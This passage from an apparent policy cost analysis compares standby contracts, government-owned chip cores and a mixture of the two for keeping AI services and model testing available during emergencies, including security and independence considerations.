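The mixture is the cheapest of the three options for losses between about $67 million and $604 million. If a worldwide rush made the contract fail 60% of the time and doubled the surge price, the mixture would cost less than a pure standby contract for losses above about $30 million. A government that doesn't know whether a failure would cost $50 million or $500 million would therefore risk less with the mixture than with either of the other two options.

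This result depends heavily on how much the core can do alone. If the core prevented only a tenth of the loss, the mixture would beat pure standby only above $335 million. The core might prevent that little when a service is withdrawn, because 128 chips out of 1,000 can answer only about an eighth of the questions. A core is a good investment for examining models, but a much weaker one for keeping a large service running unless officials can quickly decide which eighth of the questions matters most.

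The two parts should also fail for different reasons. If the owned chips sit in the provider's data centre and use its login system, one fault could stop all 1,000 chips. The owned chips would still work if the provider's network went down, provided they were in a separate building, run by government staff and tested with at least one open-weight model.

Security could affect the cost more than chip prices. The core costs $3.2 million a year in this model because it uses an ordinary data centre. The Federation of American Scientists' lowest estimate for running CAISI+, which would have a secure building and specialist staff, is $67 million. If such a facility were used only for emergencies, it would be worth adding to a standby contract only if it protected against a loss of about $2.3 billion. But its staff would spend nearly all their time testing new models, and a government that wants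 those tests anyway should charge the emergency reserve only for the weeks when an emergency interrupts them.
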